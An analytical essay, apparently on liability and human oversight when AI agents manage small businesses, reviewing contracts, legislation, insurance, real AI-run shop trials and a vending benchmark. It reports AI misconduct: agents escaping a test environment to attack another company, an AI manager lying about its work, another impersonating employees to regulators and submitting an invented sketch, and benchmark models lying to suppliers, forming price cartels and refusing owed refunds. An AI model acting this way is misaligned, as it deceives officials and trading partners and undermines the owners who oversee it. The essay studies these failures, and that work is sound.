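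In Britain, a liquidator might instead argue that the provider had acted as a director, under the same rule by which a founder who claims to be only an investor can count as one. The provider would reply that it sold a tool and that the founder could overrule the tool's decisions. The strength of that reply would depend on how much of the AI's work the founder could see and change.

### What providers' contracts leave with the customer

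Both the laboratory that supplies the café's model and the firm that sells the management service can use their contracts to pass risk to their customers.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies the model "as is". The business customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must decide where human review is appropriate. Anthropic is not liable for lost profits or lost contracts, and its liability for anything else is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even to foreseeable losses and to claims of negligence or strict product liability. For beta services, the *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at those fees or $1,000, whichever is less.

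Anthropic promises to defend customers against third-party claims only when those claims concern intellectual property. It might have to pay the damages if the AI manager copied another café's menu, but would not if the menu omitted an allergen.

In return, the customer promises to defend Anthropic against claims that arise from breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, and the cap doesn't apply to this promise. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about individuals' rights and wellbeing since November 12. A dismissal would plausibly count as such a decision. If the AI manager dismissed a worker without human review and the worker sued Anthropic, the customer could have to pay Anthropic's legal costs and any damages, unless Anthropic's own breach or violation of law had caused the claim.

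OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are more explicit about agents. Under them, the customer decides what access and authority to give agents and is responsible for their actions, including purchases. The customer must also set limits, review what the agents do and oversee them in a way that suits the possible consequences. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main business contract has a 12-month liability cap like Anthropic's, but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A newer version, dated January 1, 2026, still excludes indirect losses, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, an automated tracker.

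The trade publication Reworked finds the same pattern at Microsoft and Google. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) describes it as usual unless the customer negotiates hard, which a first-time owner paying $49 a month can't do. If a management service at that price used the same kind of cap, the founder could recover at most $588 in subscription fees plus any share of revenue already paid. The subscription fees would cover less than half a percent of the café's $160,000 debt.

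These terms seem easier to defend for a laboratory than for a management service. A laboratory sells the same model to hospitals, games studios and cafés, often without knowing what each customer will do with it. A firm that advertises a complete company manager to beginners knows what they will use it for, and knows that many of them can't provide the oversight its supplier's contract requires.

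Contracts can't remove every protection. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a business limit its liability for harm it causes wilfully. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also cites a rule in the electronic transactions law of 49 states that lets customers reverse certain errors if the software gave them no chance to correct them, regardless of the contract's terms. But the rule protects individuals, so a café that trades through a company probably can't use it. Even if it could, the rule would only undo the purchase and wouldn't make the provider pay.

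### What outsiders can claim from a provider

The supplier and the worker never agreed to the provider's terms, so the liability caps don't bind them. But they still need a legal ground for suing a firm they have never dealt with.

A worker dismissed by the AI may have a claim against its provider if the dismissal was discriminatory. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* reports that in July 2024 a federal judge let the claim continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling did not find Workday liable. But if screening applications is enough to make a vendor an agent, a provider whose software does all the hiring and firing would struggle to argue that it isn't one.

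Product liability is less useful to either of them because it mainly covers injuries and damaged property. American courts generally don't allow claims under it for purely financial losses. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar limit, but it expressly covers software, including AI that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or that it caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

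Only human beings can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. The café itself would get nothing.

| Loss caused by a defect in the AI manager | Can the victim claim from the provider under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The supplier's unpaid bill | No, it is purely financial |
| The worker's lost wages | No, they are purely financial |
| The café's coffee machine, ruined by wrong settings | No, the café is a company and uses the machine only for business |
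| A customer's own laptop, ruined by the same fault | Yes, unless the customer uses it only for work |
| A customer's allergic reaction to a dish on an AI-written menu | Possibly |

Liability for the allergic reaction is uncertain because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A provider could argue that a wrong menu is likewise just wrong information. The customer would reply that the software that wrote the menu was defective. That seems the better argument, but no court has settled the point.

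So the directive would not shift any of the café's $160,000 debt to a provider. National contract and negligence law might, but the provider's liability caps would usually limit the café's own claim, and courts are reluctant to compensate an outsider for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

### The bills in Congress

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to a follow-up investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes. Senators had already proposed ways to hold someone liable for harm done by AI, and a bill aimed at hacking followed in the autumn.

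Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill builds on the federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

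The bill would not help the café's creditors, because signing a bad contract and dismissing a worker aren't hacking. But if the AI manager broke into a wholesaler's website to see what rival cafés paid, the founder might be liable under the bill as the operator, alongside the developer. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley compares agents to other products whose makers are liable for reckless design, but he also wants users to be liable for reckless deployment, so the owner would share liability with the developer.

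The bill had not passed by November 9, when Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Two other proposals are more relevant to the novice's problem. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and allow liability claims when they cause harm, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that his earlier draft required providers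 of certain agents to act as a prudent person would and to keep real-time records that users can review. Contracts could not waive the draft's duties of loyalty and care. A duty of prudence would apply well to the $120,000 contract, but the draft mostly concerns agents that use online platforms on someone's behalf, so it might not cover one that runs a café.

### The cost to small owners

Providers can object that they can't foresee what every business will need. A provider that has never seen the café's lease or kitchen can't know which clause or ingredient will cause trouble. If it had to insure against everything, it would raise its prices until first-time owners could no longer afford the AI.

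The first part of this objection is weak for the café's two debts. A provider doesn't need to know anything about coffee to stop an AI from promising more money than the company has, or from dismissing someone before a human has reviewed the case. It can test for both before it has any customers. It could also turn away kinds of business it hasn't tested the AI for, such as those that handle allergens. But when a loss comes from an unusual clause in a lease, it seems fairer to leave it with the company.

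The effect on prices depends on how often things go wrong, and providers don't seem to have published that. If one company in 1,000 lost $160,000 each year, covering those losses in full would raise a $49 monthly fee to about $62. If one in 100 did, the fee would rise to about $182, which would drive away many of Polsia's customers. But if the fee stayed at $49 at that higher loss rate, suppliers, workers and owners would be paying the difference.

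If providers paid for every loss, owners would have little reason to be careful. A founder might raise the spending limit to $200,000, knowing that someone else would cover a mistake. Courts in negligence cases already divide losses according to fault, and California's AB 316 leaves that division in place, though it bars both developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. If losses were divided by fault, the provider would bear most of the loss from the supply contract if it had shipped its service with no spending limit, and the founder would bear most of it if they had switched the limit off.

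### What insurers will cover

Traynor's argument assumed that manufacturers could buy insurance, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. A café founder who had bought a directors' policy in case a liquidator sued them could find that it excluded any claim involving the AI manager.

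General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they would not have paid the café's supplier even without the new exclusions. Those exclusions matter more to the customer with the allergy. The dismissed worker's claim would normally fall under a separate employment policy, if the café had one.

Other insurers have started to cover AI systems. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. Such policies suit a provider better than a café, because the insurer can test one system and cover thousands of companies that use it. An insurer could also require a default spending limit, which would protect inexperienced owners who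 didn't know to ask for one.

But thousands of companies that share one system can also fail at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one provider's mistake. If a faulty update made Polsia's AI sign bad contracts for all its companies on the same night, the $30 million Polsia raised would cover 187 losses the size of the café's, or about 3% of the companies it reportedly runs. Making such a provider liable would help the first claimants, but the provider would become insolvent too before it could pay the rest.

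## How well AI managers have run real businesses

All four views on who should be liable depend partly on how often AI managers cause losses. If an AI manager almost never signed a ruinous contract or dismissed anyone unlawfully, the café's founder would need little business skill. A small capital requirement would cover the rare losses, providers could insure against them cheaply, and an overseer who cost $13,000 a year would be hard to justify. Some critics would still want a human who could be punished. If the AI made such mistakes every few months, someone would have to catch them, and it would matter a great deal whether a novice could.

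The most detailed evidence comes from three businesses that Andon Labs set up with real money. The oldest is the shop in Anthropic's office, which Anthropic and Andon Labs ran together as Project Vend.

| Business | AI model | Money | How the AI could spend it | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, office shops, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | Small (one quarter's sales target was $15,000) | Only through humans | Staff stocked the shelves and stepped in when deals went wrong |
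| Andon Market, San Francisco, since April 2026 | Several Claude models, starting with Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Company credit card | Shop workers, plus lab staff who helped with permits and could intervene |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, since April 2026 | Google's Gemini, later an OpenAI model | $21,000 | Accounts with wholesalers | Baristas, plus lab staff |

### Project Vend

The first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, is now mainly of historical interest because the AI shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is several generations old. The shop lost money. Its worst loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees then wanted metal cubes too, and the AI bought many and sold them at a loss. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Anthropic reported that, for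 a time, the AI told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

One mistake cost little but is more relevant to supervision than the cubes. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. The AI agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. An owner who corrected this AI manager would have had to check a week later whether the correction had lasted.

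For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to newer models and gave the AI better tools. The stock system now always showed what each item had cost, and the AI could collect payment before ordering. By December 2025 there was a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so it's unclear exactly how much each helped.

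Anthropic lists procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, the AI tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Inexperienced owners can benefit from this, because a provider can build a checklist into the service and the owner doesn't need to know why each step is there.

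An AI superior helped much less. Anthropic added an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to set targets and keep the shopkeeper from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up an item's full price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive.

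Anthropic attributes this to the shopkeeper and the chief executive running on the same model and sharing many of the same blind spots. A second AI could still help a novice who can't check an AI manager, if the second AI used a different model or had a narrower job, such as comparing each order with the bank balance. Project Vend didn't try either approach.

The chief executive's messages would also have been a poor guide for an owner. One congratulated the shopkeeper on revenue of $408.75, or 208% of target. Further down, the same message listed sales for the quarter as $2,649.20 against the $15,000 target, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The real gap was $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is trivial, but the software could have avoided it by using a calculator, and few owners would check the subtraction in a cheerful message.

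The two AIs also made legal mistakes. One was the onion contract. The other came after an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. The AI shopkeeper offered this employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage of $16.50. Another employee had to point out that the wage was too low and that the AI had no authority to hire anyone.

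A novice would probably have caught the wage mistake, since most people know that a minimum wage exists and can easily look it up. The problem with the onion contract was much harder to spot. In both cases, a colleague who happened to be reading the conversation corrected the mistake. An office full of curious people is unusually likely to catch such mistakes, and the café's founder wouldn't have that help.

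But the same colleagues made the job harder by trying to buy gold bars below the market price and talking the AI into deals for fun. When they began to lose interest, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try. The AI at the Journal started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Most café customers wouldn't spend days talking a manager out of its money, but a fraudster would, and could find the café's email address as easily as a supplier could. Anthropic thinks the weakness comes from training models to be helpful, which led the AI to run the shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

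### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 to open a store and make a profit. SFist (2026) reports that Luna was given no other parameters, and that the founders didn't expect the business to be lucrative.

Luna chose the merchandise, arranged rubbish collection and had a security system installed. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that it advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It reasonably rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Pirate Wires, whose reporters visited the shop, reports that Luna hired three people.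 Luna forgot to schedule anyone to work on the shop's opening day, April 1, 2026.

The evidence about Luna's honesty is weaker. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, watched its employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote the summary, so its wording may be unreliable. The claim that Luna lied is at least plausible, given the invented progress reports at HurumoAI.

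There is better evidence that Luna monitored staff. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes Luna's messages from a day when the only worker on duty left the shop. Luna wrote "STOP, please do not leave", then used the front-door camera to confirm that the store was empty with its door open, and recorded this as a significant performance issue. Many human managers would have done the same, but a European owner might not know that an AI used to monitor staff performance in this way is a high-risk system under the AI Act.

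KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In mid-September, five and a half months after opening, the shop had made sales but no profit. An inexperienced owner might well have believed the forecast, since they would have had little else to judge it by.

The rent would make it hard for any manager to turn a profit. At $7,500 a month, the lease costs $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. If half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, the shop has to sell about $500 worth a day just to cover the rent, before it pays any wages. Andon Labs took on the lease, not Luna, so the losses don't reflect only the AI's judgement. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), also summarised by an AI, links "significant financial losses"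 to the dismissal of an employee. None of the detailed accounts of the dismissal supports this link, and the rent is a much simpler explanation for the losses.

### The dismissal

In mid-August 2026 Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, the first case it knew of. The title of the lab's own account, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", describes what happened more accurately than most of the headlines did.

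Luna wrote a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning. Repeated lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

Luna then lost track of the policy. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness each time. One morning the employee said they would arrive at 10:45, then clocked in at 11:08. Luna had replied "no problem at all" and added that the shop was always quiet at that hour.

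After this had gone on for months, Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It said dismissal would be premature because no earlier formal step was on file, but offered to go further if the staff saw a reason to. The staff replied that formal conversations had already taken place and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna concluded that the warnings hadn't worked and recommended "parting ways". The staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

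Mint reports that Luna had issued no warning before the staff intervened, but Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* mentions earlier warnings and extra training. Mint names the model as Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop had changed models by July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, so both names could be right for different months.

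Humans reminded Luna of the rule, supplied the fact that changed its recommendation, and made the final decision, so it's a stretch to call this an AI firing someone. Luna's first proposal was reasonable given the record it had, and so was changing it when new information came in. But Luna couldn't check that information, because the conversations had taken place offline. If the café's founder wrongly remembered giving a worker a formal warning, the AI manager would turn that memory into a well-written case for dismissal, which the founder might then take as independent confirmation.

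The case was also legally easy. Most employees in California work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful, such as discrimination. A British or Swedish employer would normally have to justify both the decision and the procedure, which might be difficult if the manager had spent months telling the worker that lateness was no problem.

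Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the experiment had not shown the AI to be more ruthless. His view is consistent with the logs. In July, Luna let another late opening pass. An employee warned of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the episode as "no issue". Claude Fable 5 was a much newer model than the one the shop had started with, so using a better model did not by itself end the passivity.

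Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". A lenient manager still costs the owner money, but the accounts don't show the loss because it comes from missed sales on quiet mornings.

### Andon Café

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with $21,000 and an AI manager called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the initial contracts and permits, designed the menu, found suppliers, interviewed baristas by phone and decided whom to hire. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune (2026). Much of this would take a first-time owner weeks of reading official websites. Mona's work is probably the strongest evidence so far that an AI manager can do things a novice can't.

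Mona sometimes got around paperwork in alarming ways. Many Swedish official services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a particular person, so software can't have one. According to the account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona filed one permit application without BankID and attached a sketch it had made up. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

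The emails seem more serious than anything in Project Vend. An official who relied on them would have believed that two real people had made those statements. The employees might have had to prove that they hadn't, and the company would have had to explain the emails. A founder who saw only the result, a permit or a polite reply from the city, would have had no reason to check how Mona got it.

Ordering was Mona's weakest area. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Some days it ordered too much bread. Other days it missed the ordering deadline,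 so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed a limit on how much the model could read at once, which made Mona, the AI manager, forget old orders. The mistakes cost little because the goods were cheap. An AI manager with the same fault and a larger budget could sign the same annual supply contract twice.

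The baristas put the useless purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, still thought Mona was a surprisingly good boss. It communicated well and let him add his own items to the menu, and he found the job nicer than his previous café jobs, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. Managing people and managing stock are evidently separate abilities in an AI, so an owner can't reliably infer one from the other.

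The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. Some customers came because of the AI, including a student who told Euronews (2026) that she wanted to see what a café with an AI manager was like. By the time of an Associated Press report in May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original $21,000 was left, according to Daily Sabah. Andon Labs hoped that most of the spending was one-off setup costs, which was a fair explanation for a café a few weeks old.

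Half a year later, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona made fewer than 10 sales on most days, according to a column by Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, the fees for running the AI model equalled or exceeded the takings. Even if every customer spent 100 kronor, 10 sales would bring in 1,000 kronor, compared with an average of about 3,100 a day in the first two weeks. A series of news items in November about the café's troubles appears to be based on this one column.

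Those fees undermine the main commercial argument for an AI manager, that it costs less than a human one. A café this small wouldn't employ a manager, because the owner would do the work unpaid, so the AI adds an expense even though it surely costs less than a manager's salary.

*Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), on the Vietnamese site Kenh14, seems to retell the same column and offers an explanation for the empty tables. Over the summer Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether because unsold pastries were being thrown away. By November the only food left was a chocolate ball sealed in plastic. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, described office workers and families who came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out, some vowing not to return. Customers could complain to Mona through a telephone on the wall, but it kept repeating the opening hours. By then Andon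 Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

Anyone standing in the café at noon could have spotted this mistake, even without expertise. But a nominal owner who read only reports would have learned that food waste had fallen to zero, which looks like an achievement.

With only $5,000 left, so few customers and two baristas to pay, the café could hardly have survived from May to November on its own. Andon Labs presumably added money or paid some of the costs itself. A founder in that position would have had to decide, on the AI manager's advice, whether to put in more savings or close.

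### What a simulated year can show

Testing AI managers in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also uses a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model gets $500 and a vending machine, and tries to end one simulated year with as much money as possible. It is harder than the original version. Suppliers may overcharge or deliver something other than what they promised, deliveries run late, firms go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In an "arena" version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

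The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on September 24.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
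| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Progress has been fast. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made headlines with about $8,000, roughly half of what GPT-6 Astra made. There is still plenty of room for improvement, since Andon Labs estimated when it launched the test that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Models that are more capable in general don't always run the business better. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's most capable public line, ended with only $5,422.

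Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda after the supplier had refused its request for $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

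The lie worked, so an owner who judged the AI manager by the café's profits would see cheaper soda and think the AI had negotiated well. A real supplier who found out might stop dealing with the café or sue it for misrepresentation. Cartels are worse, because price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States. Under Delaware's draft bill, a court would presume that an AI manager that joined a cartel did so intentionally. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that a model can score highly without being dishonest, so owners and providers don't have to choose between profit and honesty. But someone has to check how a model made its money to tell whether it was honest.

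Some of the misconduct may come from the test itself. The instructions say that the model's performance depends solely on its final bank balance, so ignoring a refund request improves its score, and the test includes no lawsuits or regulatory inspections. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test yields individual observations more than a firm ranking of the models' reliability. Petersson replied that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown this of current models. He is right that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to give the model a bank account. Still, a café founder who wrote "make as much money as possible" in the instructions would recreate one of the conditions under which the models lied.

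The simulation is good for comparing models, because each one faces the same conditions several times. It also tests whether a model can stay on task for a year, which early models often failed to do. It is much less useful for predicting how well a model would run a café, because the simulated business has no employees, lease or food safety rules, and customers arrive even if no one has tried to attract them. Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into almost $5,500 in the simulation, but in Stockholm, Gemini used up three quarters of $21,000 within weeks.

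Finding customers seems to be a large part of the gap. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and compete to make a profit in the real world. In early December 2026 it listed 15 ventures, including Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs. Ten had sold nothing, and the other five had made 12 sales in total. All 15 were losing money, with a combined loss of $2,742. Most human founders also sell little in their first weeks, so these figures may improve. For now, they are not evidence that an AI can make up for an owner's lack of a business idea and experience.

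### How far the trials apply to a first-time owner

Andon Labs was involved in all of these trials. Its business is testing AI, so even a shop that fails can be useful to it, whereas a founder who has put their savings into a café needs the café to make money. This may have made the results look worse than they would elsewhere. For example, a founder trying to make a living might have chosen a cheaper lease. Services like Polsia manage far more companies, but nearly everything known about those companies comes from the services themselves.

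The trials show how AI managers perform under much better supervision than a novice owner could give. When Luna broke its instructions, a monitoring program alerted people who understood language models and could step in at once. Humans placed the orders in Project Vend and reviewed the dismissal in San Francisco. A nominal owner would have had none of this help unless the provider supplied it.

The trials also provide very little evidence about rare disasters. None of the three businesses is known to have run up debts anywhere near the invented café's $160,000, but together they had traded for only about two years by early December 2026. Suppose a loss of that size hits one AI-managed company in ten each year. The chance of seeing none in two company-years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. At one company in 100 the chance is 98%, and at one in 1,000 it is 99.8%. The trials can't distinguish between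 these rates, so they can't show whether providers could afford to cover such losses.

Newer models will probably do better. The simulation results have improved month after month, and a model that can read more text at once should lose track of fewer orders and handbooks. But two problems don't look like a lack of intelligence. Luna remained lenient after a switch to Claude Fable 5, and the café was short of food while a newer OpenAI model was running it. In both cases, the AI dealt with the immediate problem, a late worker or a bin of stale pastries, without considering what the business needed.

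Nobody has compared an AI manager with the same novice running the business alone, which is the comparison that matters most for the café's founder. About one in five new American businesses closes within a year with humans in charge. A first-time owner might also have ordered too much bread, and would have been slower with the permits, but an owner behind the counter would have seen the lunchtime customers leave.

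The people who caught the mistakes were rarely business experts, but each had a source of information besides the AI's account. A barista knew that the café had no stove, an office worker had heard of an odd law about onions, and the lab's staff knew that a handbook existed.

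## Whether an owner without business experience can check an AI manager

The café's founder knows less about running a café than the AI manager does, and most of what they know about their own café comes from the AI manager's reports. Owners have always had this problem with human managers, which is one reason large companies pay auditors. But lacking business knowledge is a separate problem from lacking information about the company. For example, the Stockholm baristas didn't need management training to catch Mona's ordering mistakes.

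### Checking results and checking reasons

An owner can check what the AI manager achieved or why it decided as it did. Results include the cash in the bank, the number of refunds and whether there is anything to eat at noon. A novice can check most results, provided the figures come from somewhere other than the AI manager. Reasons are harder, because the founder has to notice what is missing from an argument. A rough division for the café might look like this:

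| What the founder wants to know | Can a novice find out? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How much cash the café has | Yes | The bank's own app |
| Whether customers are unhappy | Usually | Public reviews, or an hour at the counter |
| Whether the café can pay next month's bills | Mostly | Suppliers' statements and signed orders, set against the bank balance |
| Whether a supplier's price is fair | Sometimes | Quotes from other suppliers |
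| Whether a dismissal is lawful | Rarely | Some employment law |
| Whether a lease lacks a clause the café needs | Hardly ever | Knowing what such leases usually contain |

Results arrive too late to check some decisions, such as the $120,000 contract, and a menu that omits an allergen causes no complaints until someone with the allergy eats the dish. Good results can also have bad causes, as when a model saves money by refusing refunds the company owes.

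The founder has to check the reasoning to catch such mistakes in advance. An experiment with programmers suggests that beginners are bad at this and don't know it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it had an error that the check missed. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

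Participants readily spotted the errors that made the check fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. People who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject helped, rather than being used to the tool.

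In one task, which a shopkeeper would recognise, the AI had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task didn't reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero. Someone who can't read code could run this test, but they would have to think of refunds first. Participants fixed the error 75% of the time, the highest rate for any task, compared with 8% on the hardest task.

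In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory check. In 23 cases this was too general to help much, such as asking the AI to "check" its own code. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the error but did not recognise it. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five after 34 of the 43 failures, so the founder's feeling that a contract looks fine is poor evidence that it is.

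A founder with savings at stake would presumably try harder than a volunteer with a practice problem, and some participants admitted that the tasks felt unimportant. But a programmer can run a test and see the answer in a second, whereas a founder has no similar way to check how a lease will turn out in its third year.

### Kenyan owners and their AI adviser

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Kenya in which business owners had to judge an AI's advice. The 640 participants, recruited through Facebook advertisements, ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, internet cafés and other small businesses. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so many of them were close to being novices.

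The researchers randomly gave about half of the owners a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It answered each question with three to five suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The other owners received a business training guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups four times about their revenue and profit.

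On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that it made performance nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses started below the median. It may have improved performance by more than 15% for those who started above it. The evidence for the harm is stronger. In the 2024 version, whose estimates differ slightly, the loss was statistically significant (p = 0.007), while the gain fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

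The researchers found no sign that stronger owners asked better questions. A program trained on the owners' messages did no better than chance at telling stronger owners from weaker ones. Both groups asked about similar topics, and the assistant gave them similar advice, with about two dozen suggestions each on average.

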